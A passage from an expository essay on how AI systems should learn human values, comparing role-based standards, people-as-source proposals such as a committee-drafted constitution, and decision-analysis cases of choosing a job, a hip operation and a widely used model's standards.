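- respects other people's values, and may refuse to harm them

They add that RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers typically ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it themselves. The annotators' choices are then data about a standard. This would remove or reduce several of the measurement problems with preferences, but related problems return when people have to agree on the standards:

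| Problem | What the change removes | What returns |
|---|---|---|
| Putting different people's values on one scale | Nobody has to add up utilities | People have to settle whose objections count most |
| Giving one score to everything | Each role can have its own standards | Standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict |
| Preferences that change | The system needn't pick one version of the person to satisfy | Someone has to distinguish growth from manipulation |
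| Words that mean different things to different people | Very little | People may all accept "be respectful" and apply it differently |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the example of a language model that can write copyrighted stories to illustrate the problem of whose objections count. Most users might say they would enjoy the stories, but the developer could give copyright holders a veto. For judgements about harm, the developer could give more say to the people who would be most affected. These rules don't require a common unit of utility, but they still determine how much weight each person gets. Someone also has to ask people whether they accept the rules, and the answers may depend on how the rules are described.

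People may not agree at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use standards people would hypothetically agree to, and that people can use separate AI systems when their choices hardly affect others. They also expect people to agree more easily on principles than on a single scale for ranking all consequences. That seems right, but partly because principles can be vague. Nearly everyone could support "Avoid harm" and still disagree about a particular request. Hypothetical agreement is also hard to check, since no one actually votes.

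Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Even one that met all their standards would have to find out what an extra hour of travel is worth to the job seeker. Their proposal mainly changes how the assistant uses the answer, and lets it say that two jobs are too hard to compare.

### People as the source of human values

In a post about how people can oversee advanced AI, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally the source" of information about human values. Something can't be a human value unless people hold it, and an AI system's action doesn't align with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. They conclude that confirming a system is aligned will always require some human input.

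They don't claim that people describe their values accurately. They recommend going beyond quick preference judgements, to deliberation among people from varied cultures, incentives to think carefully, and help from AI in countering biases. They sketch how people might write a constitution, a set of principles for an AI system to follow:

1. Carefully selected and trained people answer a series of questions and discuss them.
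2. The AI drafts a constitution from their answers and shows what it would do in different situations.
3. The people criticise the draft. Their objections may reveal values that the AI missed, or exceptions that they forgot to mention.
4. The AI revises the draft, and can challenge criticisms that seem inconsistent with what people said earlier.

This approach is much closer to an interview with a decision analyst than to a series of pairwise comparisons. It also lets an AI system do most of the drafting and some of the questioning.

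A reader named Charlie objected that a committee is a physical system, which a sufficiently capable AI could predict. If the prediction was accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. He also doubted that more reflection would make people "accurate", since their conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed an argument.

Bridgers and colleagues reply that developers would need human input to check whether the predictions were accurate, and would need to keep checking because values change. This is a good reply to the idea of dispensing with people altogether, but testing the predictions wouldn't require a real committee for every decision. The reply also doesn't fully answer the point about framing. If a committee would approve a rule after reading one set of arguments and reject it after reading another, a perfect predictor would predict both verdicts, and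 someone would still have to decide which arguments the committee should read.

The definition is easy to satisfy. An action that nobody could endorse is certainly out of line with human values, but among billions of people almost any action will have some supporters. The argument therefore shows that people must take part, but not how many, which ones, or how to settle their disagreements.

### A job, a treatment and an AI model

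The best arrangement depends on how much is at stake, whether people can reverse the decision, and how many it affects:

| | Choosing a job | Choosing a medical treatment | Setting the values of a widely used AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Moderate | High, sometimes life or death | Often small in one conversation, large in total |
| Reversibility | Usually possible, at a cost | Often impossible | The developer can retrain the model but can't undo its past effects |
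| People affected | One household | A patient and their family | Possibly millions, most of whom took no part |
| Argument for replacement | A program alone | A program that interviews the patient | A program that interviews a large sample |
| Argument for assistance | The job seeker's right to revise | A clinician's check and the patient's right to revise | Independent audit and a shared right to revise |
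| Role-based standards | An assistant that informs and leaves hard choices open | An assistant that informs without steering the patient | Negotiated standards for each use of the model |
| People as the source | The job seeker decides | The patient decides what matters | A varied group deliberates and reviews the results |

For most job seekers, a program without an analyst is a reasonable choice. They can question its result before accepting a job, and they will soon find out if they misjudged how tiring the commute would be. A human analyst is worth paying for when more is at stake, such as when the job means moving a family abroad.

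The case for having a person take part before the decision is strongest in medical treatment. In 1989 Brown, then 55, had to choose between replacing an arthritic hip immediately and waiting about ten years. His surgeon advised waiting. Brown used the decision as an exercise in a school course, combining the surgeon's factual judgements with his own values. Most of the pupils voted for immediate surgery, as did Brown. The surgeon admitted to underplaying some considerations and agreed to operate.

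Brown illustrates the reasoning with a choice between immediate surgery and waiting. He gave surgery a utility of 90 if he never needed a second operation and 50 if he did. With a 40% chance of a second operation, the expected utility of surgery was 74, compared with 60 for waiting. Surgery would stay ahead unless that chance rose above 75%, so Brown and the surgeon, who knew more about the risk, could have disagreed widely about it without changing the recommendation. But Brown knew more about how bad the pain was, and if he had minded it less and given waiting a utility of 75, waiting would have had the higher expected utility.

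Two months after the operation, Brown went to a high-impact aerobics class, which dislodged the new hip, and he still had a painful limp 20 years later. He had misjudged his own behaviour, which doesn't show that his values were wrong. But he couldn't choose again, so a patient's right to revise is useful mainly before surgery. A program could ask the questions at home on two different days, and a clinician could then discuss any changes and look for misunderstandings. Some patients might speak more freely to a program. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reports early evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to an AI interviewer as to a human, particularly about sensitive topics, though it calls for more research. A human interviewer still seems safer for a frightened patient.

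A widely used AI model has too many users for analysts to interview them all, so programs would have to do much of the asking. The same scale is also a reason to keep analysts involved, because a poorly worded question could distort the model's behaviour for everyone, including people who never saw it. Role-based standards are most useful here, because users want different things and nobody needs to combine all their preferences into a single ranking.

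The shortage of experts is a weaker excuse here than in the other two cases. Suppose a bad set of standards would cost each of 100 million users £1. Howard's rule would then justify spending £1 million to improve the decision, enough for trained people to frame the questions, interview a sample in depth and audit the rest. The right to revise also has to work differently. A job seeker can reject a recommendation, but one user shouldn't be able to change a shared model for everyone else. The developer would have to say in advance who can reopen a standard, what evidence they need, and who decides whether to change it.
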